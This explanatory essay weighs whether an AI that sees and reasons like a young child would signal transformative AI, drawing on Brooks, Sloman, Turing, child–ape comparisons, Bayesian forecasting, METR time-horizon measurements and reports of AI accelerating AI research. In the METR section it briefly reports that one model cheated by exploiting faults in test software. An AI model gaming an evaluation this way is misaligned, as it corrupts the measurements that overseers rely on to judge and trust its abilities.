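# Would an AI that sees and reasons like a young child signal transformative AI, and which tests would show it?

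## The question and the terms it turns on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence (AI) that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, so forecasters look for earlier achievements that would signal it is close. One old candidate is a machine that sees and reasons like a young child. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, set four goals for his field in terms of children's ages. Telling cats from dogs in photographs is a much weaker candidate, which machines achieved years ago.

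The child proposal raises two questions. The first is whether an AI that sees and reasons like a young child would show that transformative AI is near. The second is which test would show that such an AI exists, since a computer can pass a test written for four-year-olds while having little else in common with them. The answers are independent. A forecaster might be sure that child-like reasoning would be decisive but regard every existing test of it as worthless, or might trust the tests but think the result unimportant.

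### Transformative AI

The term in this sense comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a grantmaking foundation that was about to make risks from advanced AI a priority. His short definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a longer definition, which AI can meet in any of these ways:

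- AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

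Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. The short one is about what happens to the world, while the item about jobs is about what AI systems could do at a competitive price, whether or not employers use them yet.

Even the longer definition is loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky wrote for, later reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because it sounds so similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

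Forecasters who want a numerical threshold use economic growth instead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months on questions about catastrophic risk. Eighty were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and the rest were experts. One question was whether, in some year up to 2100, inflation-adjusted world output would exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier full year. A follow-up survey of the participants, described in Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, used the same test to define transformative AI. World output has lately grown by around 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. At 15% a year, it would double in five years. The test compares output with the highest earlier year, rather than just the year before,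 so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count.

A public bet from August 2026 has almost the same form. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US output per head, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person win. The odds imply a 20% chance of such growth. Neither test includes a condition about AI, so a growth spurt from some other cause would satisfy both.

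### How it differs from artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. It is defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined mainly by its effects. Definitions of AGI vary considerably. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it again independently in 2001. The paper, from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a system on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

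*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at the abilities of a well-educated adult and scores AI systems from 0 to 100%, weighting ten areas of ability equally. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, which toddlers do every day. Researchers call such a mix of very strong and very weak abilities a jagged profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems of 2025 fail this definition because their profiles are jagged. The definition requires an AI to match a well-educated adult in every area, and great strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another.

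Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be a less restrictive idea than AGI. AI that sped up a few important sciences could remake the world, and so be transformative, without being AGI, because it could still be poor at much that people do easily. The growth test instead makes transformative AI the more restrictive idea. The tournament's follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or AI that powers a comparably profound transformation. Superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and transformative AI, defined by 15% growth, a 3.8% chance. The experts' figures were 25% and 16%. These answers deserve some caution because the same superforecasters gave 15% growth a 3% chance by 2100, and the chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070.

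In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI systems surpass people in most cognitive and physical tasks, which many would call AGI. The economists still expected the US economy to grow by only about 3.5% a year. Most of the disagreement among the experts surveyed was about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not how fast capabilities would advance. So two forecasters can agree about what a child-like machine could do and still disagree about whether transformative AI, judged by the growth test, is near.

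### What young children can do

Developmental psychologists describe roughly the following course, though the ages are averages and healthy children differ by many months.

A child of about two recognises familiar kinds of things in forms she has never seen. After meeting the neighbour's terrier, she points to a cartoon dog in a picture book and says "doggy". She reasons mostly about objects close at hand. When a ball rolls under the sofa, she knows it is still there and goes round the back to get it. She speaks in short phrases such as "more milk".

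At about four, she can notice that a drawing of a bicycle is missing a wheel. She also begins to reason about what other people believe, including when they are wrong. If her brother secretly moves their father's keys, she expects her father to look first on the hook where he left them. She speaks in whole sentences and can tell her grandmother what happened at nursery that morning.

By age six, many children can build a toy from a sheet of pictures, which requires matching a flat drawing to the solid object in their hands. Six-year-olds often understand that spreading out a row of sweets does not make more of them, while most four-year-olds do not. A six-year-old can also follow a story over several evenings and explain why a character was cross.

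In a real child these abilities work together. Sloman tried to capture this in *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, which proposed in the early 2000s that researchers aim for a robot with many of the abilities of a child between two and five. He described the target in short scenes, like those in a film script. In the simplest, a child wants a box from a high shelf and climbs a ladder to get it. In the next, the box is too far to one side, so the child climbs down, moves the ladder and tries again. Somebody then asks the child why he is climbing, and he replies that he wants the box. Replying "to increase my height above the floor" would be accurate but would not properly answer the question. In later scenes the child puts a ladder together from parts, refuses to climb it because the rungs are loose, and suggests nails or glue.

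Sloman thought a full project would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of such scenes. He aimed to understand minds and did not forecast what would follow if the robot worked. He did think modelling a child might be a crucial stage towards anything like an integrated adult.

### Three meanings of "child-level"

A newspaper report that some system has reached "the level of a four-year-old" could mean any of three things.

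The least demanding standard is that the system gets as many test items right as the average four-year-old. This is easy to check, but it supports the larger conclusion only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the intended ability in the kind of subject taking it. Burnell and colleagues list ways this can fail with machines. For example, the system's training data may have included the answers, or a quirk in the question format may inflate its score.

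A stronger meaning is that the AI has a child's general competence, which lets her cope with cases nobody prepared her for. Sloman had this in mind when he required a robot to manage a large set of scenes without anyone programming or training it for each. He argued that a single score necessarily misleads because it reduces a many-sided assessment to one dimension, and he preferred structured descriptions of what a system has and has not achieved.

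The last meaning is that the AI can learn as well as a young child. A four-year-old knows little, but she picks up new words, games and tools quickly and from modest experience. A machine could have all her present skills without this ability, and one that had the ability could still know less than she does. Some researchers think this ability is the property worth measuring in any intelligent system. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises definitions of AGI based on matching people at a range of tasks, and favours measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

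GPT-5 got full marks in school mathematics and none for retaining new experience. It can pass tests far beyond any four-year-old, but it still lacks part of what makes a four-year-old a good learner.

### Benchmarks, milestones and signals

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another or with people. For example, a benchmark could be a thousand photographs of cats and dogs, with one point for each correct label. A milestone is a specified event or score that forecasters treat as evidence about what comes next, such as an AI system first beating the average six-year-old on a given benchmark. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, mention a survey in which experts estimated when AI would pass third grade, the American school year for children of about eight.

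Cremer and Whittlestone wanted something more selective than a list of such dates. They have experts name milestones on the way to some large change, draw arrows showing which depend on which, and then watch those that many others depend on. They call these "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. A milestone can also signal that a change is coming without helping to cause it.

A signal is a milestone that is much more likely to occur if transformative AI is near than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

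posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A forecaster's prior odds are her odds on a claim before an observation, and her posterior odds are her odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, so her prior odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Her milestone is a robot completing, within two years, a set of ladder scenes it has never encountered. She thinks this has a 60% chance of happening if transformative AI is less than ten years off and a 10% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 6. If a robot succeeds, her odds rise to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. If two years pass without a success, the ratio is 40% ÷ 90%, or about 0.44, and her probability falls to 10%. If the milestone were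 instead another program that tells cats from dogs, she would put its chance at about 99% either way. The ratio would be almost exactly 1, and her probability would stay at 20%.

This calculation does not include the difficulty of a task. Even a hard and impressive achievement is of almost no use to a forecaster if it is about equally likely whether or not transformative AI is near.

A good signal must also have a real chance of occurring, or nobody will learn anything by waiting for it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) combines the two requirements in a measure called value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to a question to move her view. Eight superforecasters used it to rate how informative various questions were about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, a different outcome from transformative AI. A well-known bet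 on whether a machine will pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, would on average have settled 0.27% of their uncertainty. A question about AI causing deaths on a large scale, with an ineffectual response, would have settled 6.34%. The panel was very small, but the result suggests that a famous milestone can be a poor signal.

Forecasters hold three main views of an AI that sees and reasons like a young child. Some think it would be the decisive sign of transformative AI, with a very high likelihood ratio, because a child's common sense is the hard part of intelligence and the rest would follow quickly. Others think AI might transform the world without a child's abilities, or might have those abilities and change rather little. A third group expects that no single ability will be widely accepted as a sign, because people who disagree about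 transformative AI will also disagree about the likelihood ratio.

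## The case that matching a young child would be the decisive sign

People who expect a great deal from a child-like machine seldom set out their whole argument. Put together, it has three steps:

1. The hard part of intelligence is already present in a young child.
2. What separates the child from an adult is mostly teaching and experience, which a machine could get quickly and its owners could then copy to other machines.
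3. Adult-level ability that anyone can copy would transform the economy.

If all of this is true, an AI that matched a young child would have only relatively easy steps left before it changed the world. But most writers associated with the argument accept only part of it, and some of their reasons conflict.

### Where the hard part lies

Alan Turing gave the oldest version in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that also introduced the Turing test. He suggested that researchers write a program to imitate a child's mind rather than an adult's and then educate it. He thought an adult's mind came from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He guessed that the state at birth was simple, and compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Researchers would find a good "child machine" by trial and error, much as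 evolution does, but faster, because an experimenter who spots a weakness can often think of a remedy. Teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

Turing believed that teaching and experience account for most of an adult's mind. He hoped the child machine would be easy to program, so he did not think a child already has the hard part of intelligence. The child he meant was also a newborn, whereas a four-year-old has had four years of education.

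The roboticist Hans Moravec came closer to saying that the hard part comes early. In *Mind Children* (1988) he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, while nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined animals' ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, but has barely begun to improve abstract thought, which is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing therefore feels easier to people than abstract thought because they are much better at it.

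Using this to support the argument about children has two difficulties. First, monkeys also see and move very well, so if seeing and moving are the hard part, a robot monkey would be nearly as good a sign as a robot child. Second, how long an ability took to evolve is an unreliable guide to how long engineers will need to build it. Recognising objects by sight is an ancient ability, yet machines improved rapidly at it in the 2010s once they had enough labelled photographs to learn from.

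Sloman also thought that much of a child's ability came from evolution, but he was considering her whole mind. He thought newborns had more than a few general learning mechanisms, needs and drives. Millions of years of evolution had probably also given them something more specific, such as a readiness to treat objects as still existing when out of sight. He preferred that researchers target a child of two to five rather than a newborn, because they can see what she has become and work backwards to what must have been there at birth. He also preferred her to an adult because a child of four or five can still grow up into a member of almost any human culture, so her ways of learning must be extremely general.

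Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, takes this argument furthest. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, he argues that a strong mind depends on many ideas about how to learn and think, that evolution found these ideas through an enormous search, and that people trying to build AI have found few of them. In his example, a child forms the concept of a chair largely by herself, rather than mainly copying it from adults, and then learns that the word "chair" goes with it. He contends that language models and image generators do not gain concepts this way, and that people who ask whether AGI is near are really asking about this ability.

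Elsewhere Benson-Tilsen guesses that nearly all children have nearly all of what he calls the "intelligence juice". He thinks adults overlook it because they don't appreciate how much a child does in constructing her world. He states the first step of the argument more directly than most, but it is hard to see what measurement would support his guess, since the process he describes happens largely out of view.

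### Brooks's four goals

Rodney Brooks has done the most to say what matching a child would involve. In 2018 Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, set researchers four goals for a machine:

- recognise objects as well as a child of two
- follow and use speech as well as a child of four
- handle things as deftly as a child of six
- understand other people as well as a child of eight.

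Brooks's first example of object recognition is also a chair. A two-year-old can tell that something is a chair even if it has an odd number of legs, is made of an unfamiliar material or is small enough for a doll. She can also see that she could sit on a rock, and look for a better spot with something to lean against. She connects what a thing looks like with what it is for. During a public talk, Brooks invited a two-year-old on stage and held up a key from his key ring, which she had never seen. She looked puzzled, then told him with some scorn that it was a key. His third example is a giraffe. After seeing one giraffe, whether in a drawing, as a stuffed toy or for a few seconds at a zoo, a child will recognise giraffes in every other form.

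Brooks offered the giraffe as a challenge to the neural networks of 2018. AI models that take both images and text now readily name toy chairs and cartoon giraffes, although they learned from vast numbers of pictures.

His other goals are just as broad. A four-year-old follows a conversation among several people and knows which remarks are meant for her, even when nobody uses her name. She copes with strong accents she has never heard. A six-year-old ties shoelaces and eats with chopsticks. She can usually judge, before touching an object, whether to lift it with one hand, two hands, or both arms and her stomach. An eight-year-old can explain what other people believe and want, and notices when a stranger would benefit from a hint.

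Brooks deliberately proposed no test for any of this. He wanted people to judge a machine after spending a long time both with it and with children of the right age. He feared that any formal test would turn into a competition and that competitors would focus on gaming the rules. He thought this had happened with the Turing test, where rather stupid chatbots won.

This argument relies on a distinction between performance, which is doing well at a particular task, and competence, the general ability people normally infer from it. Brooks explains in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* why that inference fails for machines. In 1961 a program by James Slagle did better than students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a first-year calculus exam. A student who passes that exam can almost certainly do much else in mathematics, so the examiners need not check.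 Slagle's program could do none of those other things, but the exam could not reveal this.

This is a good reason to distrust a high score on a child's test. But Brooks refuses all tests, so two people who have both spent months with a machine would have no way to settle a disagreement about whether it understands chairs.

Brooks also rejects the larger argument. He calls the four competences crucial to AGI, but expects that achieving them all would be only "a small part of the way" to human-level intelligence, and an even smaller part of the way to anything beyond it. For example, programs would still need to look after their own needs and have a continuing existence, as even a robot vacuum cleaner does slightly when it recharges itself. AlphaGo, by contrast, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, depended on a team of engineers to keep it running and did not know that it was playing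 a game. Brooks therefore sees the lack of child-like competence as evidence that human-level AI is still distant, but does not think that achieving this competence would show that human-level AI was close.

### How far robots have come

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his latest yearly review of forecasts he made in 2018, Brooks (2026) reports less progress on child-like abilities than he had expected. Children of three or four can find their way round a cluttered house on their first visit and manage the stairs, and by four they can open doors with unfamiliar kinds of handles. Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a home robot that could get through a cluttered home and deal with even one step. He excludes small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children and useless for housework. Humanoid robots that dance and somersault do not impress him, because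 they have practised those moves for the exact floors and walls in their videos.

A nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's work if the parcels were light enough. In 2018, Brooks said that 2025 was the earliest a laboratory might show a robot carrying a parcel from a van to inside a front door, and he has seen nothing like that.

In language, by contrast, Brooks concedes that chatbots have gone well beyond the comparisons the Turing test was meant to make. But he says he was too optimistic in hoping that by 2025 people would be using conversational systems that kept track of long-term context. He thinks language models will need some form of memory for past events, and probably continual updating, before they can do that.

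In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 update, Brooks did not change his longest-range forecasts. He still expects no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also expects that no robot in his lifetime, which he assumes ends in 2050 for these forecasts, will understand its own existence, or that of people, the way a six-year-old understands people.

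He graded his own forecasts. In the same update, he marked two "no earlier than 2028" predictions correct about 18 months early because he saw no real progress towards the events. He has unusual experience to draw on, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. But his record mostly concerns robots moving through houses, so it is weaker evidence about whether a machine without a body could reason like a child.

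### Toddlers and apes

One way to investigate whether a young child has the hard part of intelligence is to compare her with an ape. Chimpanzees have no schools, cities or science, so humans should differ from them in whatever made those possible.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tasks to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantity and cause, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks included learning a solution by watching someone else and following gaze or pointing.

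| Group | Number tested | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 105 | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but scored about twice as high on the social ones. The researchers concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from one another, which then let children learn the rest of their culture's knowledge.

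This partly supports the idea that the hard part comes early, because well before school children have an ability that apes largely lack and that they need in order to be taught. But it also suggests that the usual description of the milestone is wrong, because a machine that matched a toddler only in seeing and reasoning about objects would do about as well as a chimpanzee on these tasks.

The primatologist Frans de Waal and three colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair to the apes. The experimenters were human, so the children dealt with their own species while the apes dealt with another. The children also had a parent close by. These differences could explain some of the gap on social tasks, though it is harder to believe they explain all of it.

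The child's age also matters. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014) compared children between two and four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children were ahead only on social tasks. By four, they were also ahead on physical tasks, and their social lead had grown. So at least some of what distinguishes human thinking develops after the second birthday, whether through growth, through talk with adults, or both. This makes "a young child" too vague for a milestone, because Tenenbaum's eighteen-month-old, discussed below, has yet to go through this important change and Sloman's five-year-old already has.

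### From child to adult

Suppose somebody builds a machine with the mind of a four-year-old. Turing's plan was to educate such a machine. Whether that would work depends on how much of growing up is learning and how much is brain growth.

By six, a child's brain has reached at least nine-tenths of its adult size, which seems to favour learning, but its internal organisation keeps changing for much longer. Gogtay, Giedd and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Mapping of Human Cortical Development During Childhood Through Early Adulthood*, scanned 13 young people about every two years, covering ages four to 21. Areas for basic sensing and movement matured first. Areas that support planning or combine information from several senses matured later, some around the end of adolescence. Mental capacities grow over the same period. A four-year-old can typically repeat back three or four digits, and an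 adult about seven.

This means a four-year-old probably needs more than lessons to reach an adult's abilities. It doesn't show how much of those abilities comes from brain growth, because children gain experience while their brains mature, and nobody can ethically raise a child without experience. A machine built to reproduce a four-year-old's abilities, but not whatever changes her brain over the next fifteen years, might learn many facts and still think like a four-year-old, in which case few employers would have a use for it.

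A defender of the argument can reply that computers may already have the abilities that mature late in people. For example, a computer can easily hold millions of digits in memory. Step-by-step schooling might also be unnecessary, because language models already contain much of what schools teach. In their debate, Benson-Tilsen and Demski agree that a person with all the knowledge contained in the language models of the time could do many things those models could not. Demski thinks such a person would be more than an expert in many fields at once, because she could combine what she knew across them. If that is right, adding a child's way of learning to existing AI could produce something much more capable than an ordinary adult.

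I find no demonstration in this debate that the two would combine, and that is the weak point of the reply.

A machine that learned as a child does might need a design quite different from a language model's, in which case its builders could not simply transfer the model's knowledge to it.

The owner of a trained machine can duplicate it in minutes, while a human teacher has to start again with every child. It is less certain that the machine would learn faster than a child. It can read far faster than any pupil, but a robot learning to climb a ladder has to wait for the ladder to slip. A thousand robots could practise at once and pool what they learned, or practise in simulation, provided the simulated ladders slip as real ones do.

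### From ability to a changed economy

Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told the interviewer Martin Ford that putting the mind of a one-and-a-half-year-old into existing robot hardware would be "incredibly useful as a technology". That is a much weaker claim than predicting a new industrial revolution, which Tenenbaum did not do.

Brooks gives some support to the idea that robots mainly lack minds. He pointed out in 2018 that anyone using a plastic reach grabber, the kind with two fingers and a trigger, is more dexterous than any robot hand yet built. The grabber is a very crude hand, so most of that dexterity must come from the person's brain. But Brooks does not think a better mind would be enough for every job. Helping a frail person out of the bath takes a body that can sense and control force safely, and he thinks building one involves unsolved problems of design and materials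 that machine learning will not remove.

Even a working machine needs a lot of human support. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, employs people who advise its cars remotely, and pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. So many asked at once that replies were slow, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. Copying the software did not increase the number of people available to answer.

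Physical products also spread slowly. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew about 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks regards as very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, a maker of 10,000 robots a year would need more than two decades to reach ten million a year. Software has no such limit, so if the child-like machine grew into an adult-level office worker, firms could in principle run millions of copies as soon as they had the computers. Those copies might then help design factories and robots, which would shorten the delay for physical work too. The third step is therefore much stronger for work on a computer than for work in a kitchen. The economists who expected growth of only about 3.5% a year even with extremely capable AI evidently doubted that the gains would come so quickly.

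Benson-Tilsen largely avoids this question through his definition of AGI. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he uses "AGI" for something that has very large effects on the world in the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out. A machine that had little effect on the world would not qualify, but the definition leaves open whether a machine with a child's abilities would.

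### What if nothing followed?

In an online exchange in 2026, someone who remembered Benson-Tilsen's remark about children asked him what would convince him that an AI was as smart as a four-year-old. The questioner thought such an AI would mean either that the end was near or that children had never had nearly all of the key ingredient. The dilemma was the questioner's, but it follows naturally from Benson-Tilsen's remark.

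Benson-Tilsen called it a good question and found it hard to answer. He replied that most of what four-year-olds do looks easy from outside, and is difficult precisely because it is not a task. He suggested very efficient learning as a concrete example, and children's ability to turn an improvised language into a full one also came up in the discussion. Elsewhere, Benson-Tilsen has listed achievements that would impress him, including insightful science and mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians. No four-year-old does either, so these achievements might show that a machine had the ability he attributes to children, but only after it had developed beyond a young child's level.

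The questioner's dilemma also leaves out some possibilities. The machine may have passed whatever test people chose without having a child's general competence. Demski, for example, put the writing of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, at roughly elementary-school level on his informal scale, but nobody would now call GPT-1 a child's equal. Or children may have the key ingredient after all, but the machine may fail to mature, or it may mature but take years to have its effects because it needs robots, customers and permits. If a child-like AI arrived and the world carried on as before, people who believed the argument could cite any of these explanations, and finding the right one would take time.

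Each step that could fail weakens the sign. Suppose the forecaster who gives transformative AI a 20% chance within ten years learns that an AI has matched a young child. If she gives each of the three steps an 80% chance of holding within that period, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Moving from 20% to 51% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4, which is useful evidence but not decisive. If she gives each step 95%, her probability rises to about 86% and the ratio is about 24. Both probabilities should be higher if she thinks AI could also transform the world by a route that does not depend on a child's abilities.

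## The case that AI can transform the world without matching a young child

Some people doubt the child milestone because they think AI could be transformative without a child's abilities. For example, a machine could transform the economy and still be worse than a four-year-old at finding a toy in a cluttered room. Others doubt it because they think a machine could have all of a child's abilities and change very little. Either view could be right even if the other is wrong.

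If AI could easily skip child-like competence, the absence of a child-like machine is only weak evidence against transformative AI. Suppose the forecaster who gives transformative AI a 20% chance within ten years is waiting to see whether such a machine appears in the next two. If she thinks child-like competence is an unavoidable early step, she might put the chance of the machine appearing at 90% if transformative AI is coming within ten years and 10% if it is not. If no machine appears, her 20% falls to about 3%. But if she thinks AI could easily skip that step, she might lower the 90% to 40%, and her estimate would fall only to about 14%.

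### Letting the rest catch up later

Abram Demski gives the best-developed argument that a child's abilities are unnecessary, in his 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He took the central idea from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. He argues that it is enough for language models to keep improving at the skills that speed up AI research, mainly programming and carrying out long tasks independently. AI companies concentrate on these skills partly because their own researchers use them every day.

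As models take over more of the laborious work, researchers have more time for ideas and can test them sooner. Major changes in how companies train models then come more often. Eventually the models are good enough to lead the search for fixes for their remaining weaknesses, including whatever a child still does better.

Someone at a live debate compared fixing AI's weaknesses to whack-a-mole, because new ones keep appearing. Demski replied that AI researchers can fail as often as they like and try again. He also thought the models might at some point take over the work of fixing the weaknesses.

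Demski agrees that language models need far more data than people do and perform poorly on really new problems. But he doesn't think that a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI research depends on fixing these weaknesses first.

Benson-Tilsen, who thinks children already have most of what matters in intelligence, replies that success on familiar tasks is poor evidence of a strong mind. When a program writes a competent essay, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they had thought, but he thinks they should also conclude that writing an essay takes less general intelligence than they had assumed. He adds that the text that models learn from leaves out most of the process of discovery. Mathematicians, for example, publish the finished proof and omit the false starts.

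He accepts that AI could speed up the search for AGI, but doubts that it would more than double the pace. He puts the chance that the companies' current work leads to AGI by 2030 at under 4%, and argues that doing work that doesn't lead to AGI three times faster would make little difference.

Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagree about whether faster research of the present kind would find the missing ideas. To explain how it would, Demski points only to companies having changed their methods when the old ones stalled. But Benson-Tilsen's reply is about AGI, and it is weaker against transformative AI in Karnofsky's less restrictive sense. A machine could meet that definition without ever learning to form the concept of a chair.

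### How METR measures long tasks

If Demski is right, AI should get better at adult technical work well before it gets better at what children do. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes in 50% of attempts.

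To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the human time. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

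chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and b sets how sharply that chance declines as tasks get longer. For example, with a four-hour horizon and b equal to 1, a model would have an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and the paper put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes.

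These figures measure how hard a task a model can manage, though people often take them for how long it can work alone. A model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The tasks are also self-contained, so a "two-hour task" would take a new freelancer two hours, but someone who already knew the project might need less. A model's success rate of one half at its horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

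In May 2026 METR added a warning that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) had enlarged the task set to 228 that January, but only 31 of those tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR needs many tasks that a model fails to estimate its horizon. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, horizons of 20 hours and 100 hours would produce similar data.

METR also has no human timings for most of the longest tasks, so it relies on estimates. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that errors in the task lengths probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting these errors might cut those horizons by about 30%, though the right figure could be anywhere from zero to 60%. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model also cheated by exploiting faults in the test software, so often that its score depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

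The most useful results for the comparison with children are from outside programming. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that require looking at the screen, partly because models see poorly. If that ratio held for Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon of nearly five hours would shrink to between three and seven minutes. He estimates that a slightly earlier Claude model has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

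AI could do long stretches of expert programming before it could see competently, as one would expect from Demski's argument. BabyVision tests for the same gap more directly by measuring visual skills that children acquire early.

METR's latest results also show that models are weak at a kind of adult work that matters to his argument. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth testing is a large part of research, so models that cannot do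 it still need people to direct them.

### AI at work on AI

Demski's argument is about what happens inside AI companies, some of which publish figures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In the second quarter, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a September post, the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both percentages come from ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

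A better measure for the argument is how much faster the models themselves improve. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August the company said that it had not reached this point and that the speed-up was considerable but less than double. In the version it kept private, it gave a central estimate just below double and allowed that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

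METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the cause. Staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were literally true, one would expect the pace of progress to have much more than doubled, unless something else was holding it back.

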